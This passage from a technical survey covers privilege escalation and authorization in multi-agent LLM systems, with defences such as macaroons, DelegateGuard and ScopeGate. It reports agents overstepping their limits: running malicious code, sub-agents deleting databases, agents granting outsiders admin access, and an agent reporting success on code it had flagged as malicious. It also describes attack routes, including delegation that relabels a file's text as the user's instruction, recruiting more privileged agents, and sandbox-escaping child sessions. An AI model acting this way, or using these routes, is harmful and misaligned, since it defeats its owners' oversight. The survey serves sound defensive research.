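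The effect of the extra hop is clearest in the results for GPT-4o. Systems built on this model never ran the malicious program when the user asked for it directly, but they did in 58% to 90% of trials when the request came through the web page. Triedman and colleagues attribute the difference to how agents handle status reports. An orchestrator needs these reports to recover from ordinary errors but cannot check them independently. The attacker's text reached it as a report from one of its own agents, which the researchers describe as "laundering the adversary's requests".

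One agent's warning or refusal did not always stop the others. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent added comments warning that the program was malicious but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some, with a comment warning against running it. The code-running agent ran it anyway. The models are two years old, so the success rates are a poor guide to current systems. However, orchestrators still have to rely on reports from agents that have read untrusted text.

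Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, studied what happens once an attacker controls one of the agents. A Supervisor passed each task to a Researcher, then to a Validator that approved or rejected it, and finally to an Executor that could change a database of email records. The researchers used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and repeated most experiments three times.

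In one attack, the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals, and the Executor carried out every unsafe task. The attack bypassed the Validator's judgment by design, so this result does not measure how easily an attacker could deceive a real Validator. When the researchers made the Executor check each approval's signature and separately look up the action in a written policy, no unsafe task went through, even though the Validator was still compromised.

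The researchers also tested the two checks separately, with one set of 60 trials for each arrangement. When the attacker held the signing key, the policy stopped every unsafe task and the signature check stopped none. A valid signature proves that someone with the key approved an action, but not that the action is allowed. At first, the policy copied the labels that the researchers used to score the tasks. A hand-written list of permitted actions gave the same result, though the same group wrote both the list and the tasks.

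Such a policy might not have stopped the invoice payment. Its decisions depend on the proposed action and the resources involved, not on whose request led to the action. If it let the finance sub-agent make payments of that kind, it would have allowed this one too.

In a second attack, the Researcher retrieved a document that contained a forged approval. This caused no unsafe action, even with both checks turned off, because the Validator treated the forged claim as suspicious. But the claim also led the Validator to reject 49% of legitimate tasks. Safin and colleagues reduced this to 7% by adding a model call that removed such claims before the Validator read them. The Validator then approved 3 of 72 unsafe tasks, and the Executor's checks blocked all three. The forged approval was conspicuous, so a subtler one might have got past the Validator more often.

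### Recruiting a more privileged agent

ServiceNow makes software that companies use to manage help-desk tickets and internal records. Its AI agents can find one another during a task, even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published an attack that used this feature.

Three default settings let ServiceNow agents discover one another. The language models that ServiceNow offers support discovery, agents published to the same channel automatically join the same team, and ServiceNow marks each published agent as discoverable. If an agent cannot finish a task alone, an orchestrator searches the team for one that can help. AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello found that many administrators do not realize this is happening.

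Costello tested the feature with two agents that only an administrator could use.

| Party | Relevant rights | Part in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | Could create tickets but not read other people's | Wrote a ticket telling any agent that read it to copy another ticket's contents into it |
| The administrator | Could read and change both tickets | Asked an agent to categorize the attacker's ticket |
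| The categorizing agent | Could read tickets | Read the instruction and got help from the other agent |
| The record-management agent | Could read, create and update records | Copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket |

The attacker owned the ticket, so they could read the copied text. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to send records out by email.

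ServiceNow agents normally run with the rights of the person who starts the interaction. This sensibly guards against a user who tries to exploit a powerful agent, and it resembles the intersection rule. In this attack, however, the administrator started the interaction. The attacker had only written some text, so the software never checked whether the attacker's rights covered the requested action.

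ServiceNow told AppOmni that the system was working as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk. Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News that the attack followed from the default options rather than a bug. The attack also requires the agents' tools to run without a person's approval. AppOmni recommends requiring approval for tools that change records or send email, and dividing agents into small, single-purpose teams.

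Both measures would help, though AppOmni sells a product for monitoring such agents and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Small teams limit which agents an injected instruction can recruit, but a team that needs both an agent that reads records and one that edits them remains exposed. Approval works only if the administrator notices that an agent asked to categorize a ticket is about to rewrite it. Costello carried out the attack in a test setup, so it does not show how many companies had agents arranged this way.

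### Starting an agent with fewer restrictions

An agent that can start other agents may be able to escape its own limits. To prevent this, the software must ensure that a new agent can do only what its parent could, just as the intersection rule only lets permissions shrink along a chain of apps. The software may have several ways to start an agent, and it must apply this limit to all of them. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the unauthorized Cline release installed, had a series of flaws of this kind in early 2026.

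The first advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026), is dated March 2. It describes how a sandboxed OpenClaw session could start a child session under another agent whose owner had turned the sandbox off. OpenClaw now refuses to start an unsandboxed child for a sandboxed parent, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25127 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026). On March 3, GitLab's *GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3* (2026) described the same flaw for another type of session, which ran directly on the host computer.

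The developers closed that gap in the function that agents used to start such sessions. But GitLab's *GHSA-9q36-67vc-rrwg* (2026), which appeared on March 9, reported that a chat command could start the same sessions without going through the function. Four days later, GitLab's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026) reported that a sandboxed sub-agent could steer other sub-agents of the same parent, including ones outside its sandbox. It could therefore use an agent that was already running instead of starting a new one.

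In May, OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026) described a flaw involving other limits. A restricted sub-agent could start children that did not inherit the limits on how long a chain of agents could become, how many children each could have, or which agents they could control. OSV rates this flaw low severity, and Positive Technologies rates the first medium.

These advisories describe flaws, not attacks. An attacker would first have needed to influence a restricted session. The first flaw affected only owners who ran agents with different limits and let them start one another. OpenClaw's fix is stricter than the intersection rule, which would have let the child run with the rights both sessions had. Refusing to start the child is simpler and probably safer, but it prevents an owner from deliberately letting a confined agent pass a harmless task to an unconfined one.

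Coding agents that share a computer can loosen one another's restrictions by editing each other's configuration files. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, credits this attack to the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

### Outside text that becomes an instruction

A language model receives text labeled by source. Instructions from the system's developer rank highest, followed by messages from the user and then the output of tools, which includes any file or web page the agent reads. Model developers train models to follow this ranking, called the instruction hierarchy. A model may therefore ignore an instruction it finds in a file but carry out the same instruction from the user.

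These labels come from the harness, the software that runs an agent's tools and assembles the text the model reads. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Context Gets Root* that a harness can give an outsider's text more authority without malfunctioning. When a main agent delegates a task, the harness opens the sub-agent's conversation with that task as a user message. If the main agent took the task from a file, the sub-agent receives the file's instruction as if it came from the user.

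He and colleagues call this instruction privilege escalation. They order the levels as tool < user < system. Let *P*(*c*) be the level at which a piece of text *c* first enters the agent, and *H*ₖ(*c*) its level after the harness has built the *k*-th later context that contains it. Escalation occurs if

*H*ₖ(*c*) > *P*(*c*)

for some *k*. The definition covers only the change of label, whether or not any harm follows. It also separates this attack from ordinary prompt injection, in which the text keeps its low rank and has to influence the model in spite of it.

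In one pair of trials, the model GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, read instructions in a repository file to start a server with an obvious backdoor. It inspected the server and refused to start it. When the instructions were instead to delegate the job, it did so, and a sub-agent running the same model started the server.

Codex also offers automatic review, in which a separate model call approves or blocks risky actions. In another trial, the reviewer classed the server as high risk but approved it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had given no such approval, but the reviewer had read the delegated task, which the harness had labelled as the user's message.

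### The test on six coding agents

For the main experiment, He and colleagues placed attacks in a repository containing a simple to-do application, then asked the agent to set up and start the application. Of the 13 attack objectives, four involved stealing data or credentials, three involved tampering, four involved deleting or disrupting things, and two involved gaining remote control of the machine. The malicious code was in plain text, so the models could have recognized it.

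The researchers first tried three older attacks that left the text at the tool level, with up to ten attempts each. They then tried delegation, with up to ten attempts for each objective, and it eventually achieved all 13 objectives on all six systems. It also achieved all 13 on the three systems that offered automatic review, where the older attacks had achieved none.

| System and model | Objectives achieved by the best older attack, without review | Delegation: success per attempt, without review | Delegation: success per attempt, with review |
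|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 32% | 37% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 62% | Not offered |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 62% | 59% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 65% | Not offered |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 72% | Not offered |

The rates per attempt are more useful than the perfect scores, because an objective counted as achieved after a single success. In 41 attempts on Claude Code without review, the harmful task reached a sub-agent only 13 times, and the sub-agent carried it out every time, so the resistance came before the task was handed over. In one case the sub-agent ran a script that deleted a database, and only then warned about the deletion and asked whether the user had intended it. Attacks on Claude Code succeeded more often with review, in 13 of 35 attempts, but the difference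 is probably due to chance.

The attacker in this experiment had a considerable advantage over someone attacking by email, because the user had asked the agent to set up the attacker's own project. A person doing that by hand might well have run the setup script without reading it. The older attacks also used different wording, so the change of label does not fully explain the gap between their results and those of delegation.

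When an agent delegates a task, the sub-agent receives it at a higher rank and without most of the material the main agent had read. Further tests suggest that the rank matters by itself. Some harnesses let an agent store a goal, and the harness repeats it as a user message until the agent finishes. The agent may keep its earlier context, yet an attack through a stored goal in Codex achieved all 13 objectives. So did attacks through scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code.

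He et al. also gave text system-level authority by installing a custom sub-agent, whose description the harness would load as a high-ranking instruction. When the user later asked for something ordinary, such as starting the to-do application, the main agent gave the job to the malicious sub-agent. When the description stated the harmful behaviour openly, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective and configuration, and Claude Code refused in every case. When the description only pointed to a separate script containing the harmful code, the attack succeeded in all 117, including those on Claude Code.

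Attempts in this last test succeeded 80% of the time on average. The paper's text reports 100% for Claude Code without review, but its count of 13 successes in 15 attempts works out to 87%. These figures cover only what happened after installation, and installation itself succeeded in 46% to 100% of trials. For Claude Code with review, installation succeeded 46% of the time and the next stage 76%. If the two stages are independent, the whole attack would succeed about 35% of the time.

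*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Text from a web page or tool can end up in an agent's memory, configuration or skill files, which the harness later loads with more authority than the original text had.

A harness could prevent all this by keeping every piece of text at the authority level where it entered. But then a sub-agent would receive a task copied from a file as tool output, and would have no instruction to carry it out. That is the right result in the case of the backdoored server, but it would also block the task when a user asks an agent to follow a project's setup guide. The harness would need to determine whether the user wanted the agent to act on the file, which is difficult if the main agent has combined the user's words and the file's in a single sentence.

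### Two weeks on a shared server

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited 20 AI researchers to interact with a group of agents for two weeks in February 2026 and try to break them. The participants chose their own attacks, whereas scripted experiments set the route of an attack in advance. The agents ran on OpenClaw, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. They had email accounts, persistent memory and unrestricted shell access, and they talked to people and to each other on the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, and the other participants had no authority over it.

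In the most relevant case, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash stored a link to it in memory, but the researcher could still edit the document. The researcher then added special days on which agents were supposed to behave in certain ways. When reminded to follow the document, Ash at first refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal until Ash complied. Ash tried to make another agent shut down by sending it manipulative emails, and it removed people from the server.

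Ash also shared the document with another agent, although neither the researcher nor the document had asked it to. That agent then received the outsider's rules with a recommendation from an agent it worked with. The document had taken two of the routes described above, first as a standing instruction in Ash's memory and then in a message to another agent.

In another case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the deception in the channel where they had been talking, because the account's permanent identifier had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. Discord still supplied the identifier there, but Ash relied on the display name instead. It followed the researcher's instructions to delete its memory and configuration files and give the researcher administrative access.

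Some attempts failed. An agent refused to broadcast a message with hidden instructions for other agents, even when the researcher encoded the instructions or put them in an image. Two agents rejected an email from someone claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they confirmed their decision by sending a message to the owner's Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the warning had been true.

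These cases took place on a live system with real accounts, but the setup was deliberately permissive. OpenClaw's security advice is to keep untrusted people from talking to an agent directly. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how often failures occur, so the successful attacks show what is possible under those conditions.

### Agents that outlast their supervisor

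Stopping an agent does not necessarily stop the agents it has started. Suppose the user in the invoice example notices something odd and cancels the task. The orchestrator stops, but the finance sub-agent may be a separate process with its own credential. It can then keep running without a supervisor, as an orphan, and still make the payment unless the software also ends its process or revokes its credential.

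Credentials that expire quickly reduce the risk only if a child's credential cannot outlast its parent's. Suppose each credential lasts for a time *T*, and an agent can start a sub-agent with a fresh credential just before its own expires. A chain of *n* agents could then keep working for up to *nT*. With one-hour credentials, five agents in a row could continue for five hours. The software can prevent this by requiring that

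*E*(*q*) ≤ *E*(*p*)

whenever agent *p* starts agent *q*, where *E* is the time at which an agent's credential expires. The whole chain then ends when the first credential does. This is attenuation applied to time instead of to actions.

Surapani and colleagues point out that a credential can remain valid after the agents have finished the task, or expire halfway through it, so a service cannot use expiry to determine whether the task has ended. They suggest tying authority to the task, limiting how many times an agent can use it, and revoking it after events such as a cancelled workflow or a detected injection. They also suggest asking a person to confirm the most consequential actions, but asking too often leads people to approve requests without reading them or grant permanent approval to avoid being asked.

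Shapira and colleagues observed agents leaving work running after a conversation had moved on. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to keep a timestamp in a file and watch the file for changes. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In another test, Ash and a second agent relayed messages to each other for about an hour before they ended the jobs that kept the exchange going. These scripts and scheduled jobs were not sub-agents, but they raise the same problem because ending the conversation would not have stopped them.

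An attacker may deliberately make malicious instructions persist. In the tests by He and colleagues, a scheduled task could deliver the attacker's text long after the agent had first read it, and an installed sub-agent loaded again whenever the harness restarted. Revoking a credential doesn't remove the task or the sub-agent, so the owner also has to find and delete the stored task or configuration file.

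To stop every descendant of an agent, the owner needs a record of which agent started which. Limits on the size of the family make this more manageable. If each agent may start at most *b* others and the chain may be at most *d* levels deep, one agent can have no more than

*b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ

descendants. With five children per agent and three levels, that is 155. The OpenClaw flaw from May removed this bound, since children started in the affected way did not inherit either limit. A record also cannot include what Surapani and colleagues call shadow agents, which employees set up without registering them. Services may see only a shared key when such an agent acts, and revoking that key would cut off everything else that uses it.

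The owner's control also covers only the agents within the organization. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems where one organization governs every agent from those where several organizations deploy agents under shared rules. In the second kind, no single organization can act on the whole system. If the orchestrator had passed the invoice to a supplier's agent, the user's company could have revoked the credentials it had issued, but only the supplier could have stopped the agent.

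## Keeping origin and limits attached to a delegated request

In the invoice example, the payment service could verify the finance sub-agent's credential but could not tell who had asked for the payment or what the user had allowed. Several standards and research systems attach some of this information to the credential, so a service can still check it after a request has passed through several programs.

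Such a credential can keep an agent from doing things the user never authorized, but it helps less when an outsider chooses the content of an authorized action. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoices in an inbox, up to $5,000 each, and an attacker sends a convincing $900 invoice with the attacker's own account number. Paying it falls within the user's request. The attacker supplies only a value, which makes this a case of implicit designation.

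### Acting as the user or for the user

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program use someone's account without knowing the password. An authorization server checks that the account's owner agrees, then gives the program a token to present to the service.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two ways for a program to use a person's rights. In impersonation, the program receives a token that identifies only the person, so the service cannot tell the program from the person. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token names both the person and the program. A service can then apply a stricter rule to the program, for example by letting a user close an account but refusing the same request from the user's agent.

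A program that needs to call another service on the user's behalf can exchange one token for another:

1. The program sends the authorization server the user's token. For delegation, it also sends a token that identifies itself. It can specify the service it wants to call and the permissions it needs.
2. The authorization server checks the tokens. The user's token may state which programs are allowed to act for the user.
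3. The authorization server issues a new token for the target service. With delegation, the token names the user as its subject and the program as its current actor.
4. If the request passes to another program, that program can make a further exchange. The newest token then names the latest program as the current actor and lists the earlier one beneath it.

In the invoice example, the payment service would receive a token naming the user as the subject, the finance sub-agent as the current actor and the orchestrator as an earlier actor. The email's author would not appear in it, because they never held any of the user's authority.

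The standard, by Jones and colleagues, also requires a service to base access decisions only on the token's main contents and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors in the list as information. Quire, the Android defence, instead refused a request if any listed caller lacked permission. A payment service that follows the OAuth standard can log that a mail-reading orchestrator was involved, but cannot refuse the payment for that reason.

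Token exchange does not guarantee that the new token carries less authority than the original. The standard leaves that to the authorization server's local policy. Revoking the original token does not necessarily revoke the new one, so a sub-agent might keep working after the user has stopped the orchestrator.

Developers have not settled on one way to use these features for agents. McGuinness (2026) points out in a proposed standard, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing specifications do not represent delegated actors consistently across token formats. Another draft, the IETF's *AuthZ Sharing for Agents* (2026), describes an orchestrator in one organization that calls an agent in a second, which uses a server in a third. Token exchange assumes that the organizations are the same or already have a relationship, so it does not cover chains that agents form as they work. According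 to CoSAI's *After RSAC 2026 the MCP Security Question Everyone Kept Asking*, most deployments have no equivalent of a call stack for authorization. In the 1990s, Java's stack inspection could search the call stack, but only within a single program.

### Credentials that can only narrow

A macaroon is a credential that any holder can restrict before passing it on. Hacking Distributed (2014) compares macaroons to the cookies that websites use to recognize logged-in visitors. Anyone who holds either can use it, but a macaroon's holder can also add conditions, called caveats, on how, when and where it works. Adding a caveat doesn't require contacting the service that issued the macaroon.

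A chain of keyed hashes prevents later holders from removing a caveat. A keyed hash *H* turns a key and a text into a short code, and nobody can work back from the code to the key. The service keeps a secret key *K* and issues a macaroon with an identifier *m* and the code

σ₀ = *H*(*K*, *m*).

Whoever adds the *i*-th caveat *c*ᵢ replaces the code with

σᵢ = *H*(σᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ).

The next holder receives the identifier, the caveats and only the newest code. The holder can add another caveat with that code but cannot remove the last one, because that would require the previous code. The service knows *K*, so it can recompute the chain, compare the result with the code it received and check that the request satisfies every caveat.

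Let *A*₀ be the set of requests that the original macaroon allows, and *R*ᵢ the set of requests that satisfy the *i*-th caveat. After *n* caveats, the macaroon allows

*A*ₙ = *A*₀ ∩ *R*₁ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ ⊆ *A*₀.

This has the same form as the rule in IPC Inspection, but IPC Inspection combined the standing permissions of the apps in a chain, while a caveat can set a limit for a single task, such as "read only", "this mailbox" or "until 5 p.m.". In the original invoice example, where the user wanted only a summary, the read-only limit disappeared when the orchestrator reworded the task. If the user's software had added that limit to a macaroon, the sub-agent would have been unable to pay with that macaroon even if the orchestrator had left the limit out of its message.

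This works only if the payment service requires a credential derived from the user's. Otherwise, a finance sub-agent with its own payment credential could use that instead. Someone also has to add the caveats, and an agent under an attacker's influence could pass on its macaroon unchanged, giving the next agent all the authority that macaroon carries, but no more. Anyone who stole a macaroon could also use it within its caveats, unless one of the caveats tied it to a particular holder.

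### Tokens for one server

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from July 28, 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives March 30, 2027 as the target date for the next version. The protocol's authorization rules build on OAuth. The program that runs the agent obtains a token and presents it to an MCP server, which offers the tools.

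The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the agent's program to specify which server it wants a token for. Each server must reject tokens meant for other servers, so a token for a calendar server won't work at a payment server, even if the same authorization server issues tokens for both.

An MCP server often has to call another service to do its work. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server to forward the token it received. It must use a separate token issued by the other service's authorization server. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban. If servers forwarded tokens, the second service's logs might show a request as coming from the wrong program. Callers could bypass controls that depend on knowing which program is calling, such as rate limits. An attacker who broke into one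 service could use the tokens found there to access others.

The ban keeps a token from working where nobody meant it to. It does not ensure that the second token grants less access than the first, and the protocol has no standard way to list the agents behind a request. A server with a powerful token of its own can still use it for a request that began with an outsider.

The protocol's documentation does use the term "confused deputy", but for a more specific attack involving a proxy, an MCP server that gives many programs access to one outside service. The outside service treats the proxy as a single client. Once a user has approved the proxy, the service may record the approval in the user's browser and not ask again. An attacker can register a new program with the proxy and send the user a link. If the user follows it, the service finds the earlier approval and lets the attacker's program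 gain access without asking the user. The specification now requires the proxy to ask the user about each program separately.

Permissions can also grow while an agent works. If a request fails because the token lacks a permission, the specification recommends asking for a new token with more. Let *S*ₖ be the permissions that the program has requested so far and *N*ₖ those the failed operation needs. The next request is for

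*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ∪ *N*ₖ.

The union of old and new permissions spares users from approving the old ones again, and the authorization server may ask the user before granting new ones. But the set never shrinks, so an agent that needs an unusual permission for one operation may keep it for the rest of a long task. By contrast, a macaroon's holder can narrow its permissions but not expand them.

Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The New MCP Roadmap*, acknowledge that MCP's authorization assumes a person will approve access in a browser. They plan to define how agents identify themselves and delegate narrower authority to sub-agents, including when the user is absent.

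Many servers do not follow the existing rules. Authorization is optional in the protocol, and servers that run on the user's machine normally get their credentials from the local environment. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey of 7,973 live remote servers, which found that more than 40% offered tools without authentication. The survey's researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

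### How DelegateGuard limits a sub-agent

*DelegateGuard* describes a research system that narrows authority at each hop and controls where data may go. The language model can propose any action, but a program outside the model, called a reference monitor, must approve every action that moves data and every attempt to delegate.

A trusted component called an adapter first converts the user's task into a grant. In the paper's main example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarize a confidential contract, and the orchestrator hands the formatting to a sub-agent.

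| Part of the grant | Orchestrator | Formatting sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarizing the contract | Formatting that summary |
| Data it may handle | Confidential contract text | Confidential contract text |
| Operations | Read, transform, send, delegate | Transform, send |
| Destinations | The user and internal systems | The user |

Each grant also names its holder, limits how many further times an agent may delegate, and records whether anyone has revoked it. Let *L*, *O* and *S* be the data labels, operations and destinations in the parent's grant, and *d* its remaining delegation depth. The monitor creates a child grant with *L*′, *O*′, *S*′ and *d*′ only if

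*L*′ ⊆ *L*, *O*′ ⊆ *O*, *S*′ ⊆ *S* and *d*′ < *d*.

The child's purpose must also be the same as the parent's or a part of it. If the contract contains a hidden instruction to send its clauses to an outside address, the sub-agent may try to obey, but its grant does not include that address, and it cannot create another agent whose grant does.

When someone revokes a grant, the monitor also refuses every grant that descends from it. This solves the problem of a sub-agent that keeps working after its supervisor has stopped, as long as all the sub-agent's actions go through the monitor. The prototype's grants have no expiry times.

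*DelegateGuard* first tested its monitor against 45 attacks that broke the terms of a grant. The monitor blocked them all and allowed 45 matching legitimate actions, though the paper acknowledges that any monitor that applied these rules correctly would do the same. The test still shows why a monitor is useful, since the small open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, respectively. Stronger models would probably resist more often.

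A harder set of 26 attacks mostly stayed within the agents' authority. Without a defence, 18 leaked secret data. DelegateGuard reduced this to three, and so did a much simpler defence, a fixed list of allowed destinations for each task. A program that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate actions.

DelegateGuard did better than the fixed list in two other tests. It stopped all five agents that tried to act after the user had cancelled the task, and all five that tried to send the wrong data to an allowed destination. The fixed list allowed all ten because the destination was on it.

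The three leaks came from a code-review task in which the agent had to post a public comment. The monitor does not examine a comment's contents. A harmless comment and one containing a secret can have the same holder, purpose, labels, operation and destination, so a monitor that allows the first must also allow the second. In longer conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacked tasks that leaked from 38 to 9 out of 45, and all nine were again code reviews.

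The results also depend on the adapter. When the researchers added one outside destination to the user's grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 original attacks succeeded because the monitor was enforcing a bad policy. Data labels are another weak point. The design calls for the software that fetches the data to attach them, but in the set of 26 attacks, the untrusted agent declared its own labels and could omit one.

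### What deployed systems lack

*Delegation Without Trust* examines what developers get without adding a system like DelegateGuard. It assumes that an attacker completely controls the model's output and considers what would still keep the agent within its delegated authority. The table lists the paper's eight requirements and its ratings of three agent frameworks and the Model Context Protocol.

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | Model Context Protocol |
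|---|---|---|
| Each agent's authority traces back to a person's grant | No | Partly |
| Authority can only narrow at each hop | No | No |
| A stolen credential does not work for another program | No | Partly |
| Credentials expire quickly | No | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | No | Partly |
| Revocation takes effect promptly | No | Partly |
| A tamper-evident log records every privileged action | No | No |
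| A program outside the model makes the authorization decision | No | Partly |

The researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, but only read the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and the protocol's specification. The frameworks do not claim to be authorization systems, and developers can add all of these protections. The protocol's ratings are also less certain than they look, because the paper contradicts three of them in a separate comparison of standards. There, it rates the protocol as lacking automatic key changes and revocation, and as partly providing a log.

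The second row matters most for chains of agents. None of the four systems ensures that authority narrows when one agent delegates to another. Macaroons do, but they provide only some of the other protections, and the paper found no single standard that covers the whole list.

The researchers therefore combined existing techniques in a program they call a broker. At every hop, the broker issues a new token that is narrower than the last, expires quickly and works only for the agent that receives it. In 2,000 simulated chains, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 of 8,100 possible actions, compared with all 8,100 under an unrestricted credential. The paper points out that the size of that gap mostly reflects how large the researchers made the simulated environment. A more useful result is that the range of actions the sub-agent could perform stayed as narrow as its task.

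The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens. A stolen token worked when the attacker could impersonate the agent that owned it, so the scheme needs a reliable way to identify agents. The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose. They have not released the broker, and they tested it without a live model.

The first requirement also applies to approvals that one agent reports to another. In He and colleagues' experiment on coding agents, an automatic reviewer approved a dangerous server because it mistook a delegated task for the user's own words. A broker would ignore such a statement, because the receiving agent would need a token that traces back to the user. *DelegateGuard* similarly requires the user or an organization's rule to confirm a new outside destination before it enters a grant, and does not accept a message from another agent as confirmation.

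### Exposing a tool and authorizing a call

A framework that gives an agent a payment tool allows it to make payments in general. Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating, where "capability" means access to a tool, not Hardy's unforgeable reference. Checking whether the agent may make a specific payment, to a given account and for a given amount, is a separate step called per-call authorization. By default, the three frameworks in Mellafe Zuvic's audit provide only capability gating.

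A framework may check that an account number is text and an amount is a number, but an attacker's account number passes the same check. The Stripe Agent Toolkit, one of the audited frameworks, also lets developers restrict the agent's API key. This limits the kinds of operation the agent can perform, but not who receives the money.

How much this matters depends on how often models try to make unauthorized calls. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the attacker's instruction looked like a necessary part of the user's task. The average attempt rate was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models, of the kind a company might use for high-volume routine work, and 18.9% for 15 flagship models. The test measured attempts in a sandbox, so it does not show how often attackers would succeed against a deployed system.

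Individual models varied widely around these averages. GPT-4o mini attempted the unauthorized call every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. In a separate comparison of wording, Mistral Large attempted the call in about 3% of trials when the instruction was crude and 46% when it seemed to serve the task. This fits the contrast between the refusals by ambient-code's reviewer and the compliance in Khan's tests.

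The gap between the two groups is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The audit's only author, Mellafe Zuvic, also created the companion benchmark that the rates come from. The audit gives no confidence interval for either average. The separate comparison used single-turn scenarios and one way of delivering the attack, so its results may not apply to longer tasks.

To close the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate, a fixed check that runs between the model and its tools. It contains no language model, and it refuses a call unless every applicable test succeeds:

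1. The tool must be on the operator's list.
2. Restricted values, such as account numbers, must be on the operator's lists of approved values.
3. Any amount of money must be a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If the tool could do harm by running twice, the call must come with a trusted key that prevents repetition.

The operator's lists must never contain anything a model produced, even long before the task. Otherwise an attacker who could influence the model might get a fraudulent account approved in advance.

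ScopeGate refused all 48 calls in a set designed to bypass it. That set had exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which checked only whether an amount was too large. The special value "not a number" passed this check because comparing it with any limit returns false. In another test, an attacking model had 40 tries and received the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, nine malformed ones and two harmless ones. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized calls.

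These tests are small, especially the test for wrongly refused calls. ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls in that test, but a check that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow all ten about 6% of the time, if the calls were independent. A real business gains new customers and suppliers, so the operator would have to keep the lists up to date.

### Keeping outside text out of the plan

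ScopeGate checks a call after the model has read the attacker's text. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) limits what that text can influence. According to *Delegation Without Trust*, CaMeL uses the user's request alone to plan the steps of a task and how data should move between them, then holds the agent to that plan. Data carries tags that restrict its use.

If a user asks an agent to pay the invoices in an inbox, the plan might be to find the invoices, extract an account number and an amount from each, and make the payments. If an email also contains an instruction to forward the user's messages, that instruction would have no effect, because forwarding is not in the plan and the email cannot add a step. This protection works even if the model does not recognize the instruction as malicious.

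The account number is different, because the plan requires the agent to take it from the email. CaMeL can record that the number came from an outsider, much as explicit provenance does in the model language of Rajani and colleagues. A rule for the payment tool can then refuse such numbers or ask the user to confirm them. GitHub's checkout change similarly refuses a fork's code because of where the code comes from. But if the payment tool's rule allows account numbers from emails, CaMeL would let the attacker's number through.

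A fixed plan also suits some tasks better than others. An agent that pays invoices can plan its steps before it reads the invoices. But if a user asks an agent to follow a project's setup guide, the agent has to read an outsider's text before it can plan, because the steps are in the guide.

Later systems have the same difficulty with data. FIDES (2025) labels data for secrecy and trustworthiness and enforces rules about where the data may go. Untrusted Content Masking (2026) hides the untrusted parts of a web page so that the agent never processes instructions there. *Delegation Without Trust* notes that this leaves attacks in which data that looks trustworthy steers the agent without giving it any instruction. A false account number on an ordinary invoice would be such an attack.

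### The attacker's invoice

Nobody has tested all these defences on the same task, but their rules are clear enough to work out how each would handle the $900 invoice. The table assumes that each defence works as designed and that the user has authorized the agent to pay invoices of up to $5,000.

| Defence | What it checks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Whether the user's token lets this agent make payments | The attacker gets the money |
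| Macaroon | Whether the payment satisfies every caveat | The attacker gets the money, unless a caveat limits the payees |
| Model Context Protocol | Whether the token is for this server and covers payments | The attacker gets the money |
| DelegateGuard | Whether the grant covers the agent, purpose, data, operation and destination | The attacker gets the money, unless the grant lists individual payees |
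| The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* | Whether the sub-agent's token covers the action | The attacker gets the money, unless the token lists individual payees |
| ScopeGate | Whether the account is on the operator's list and the amount is below the ceiling | ScopeGate refuses the payment |
| CaMeL | Whether an account number from an email may go into a payment | The result depends on the rule for such numbers |

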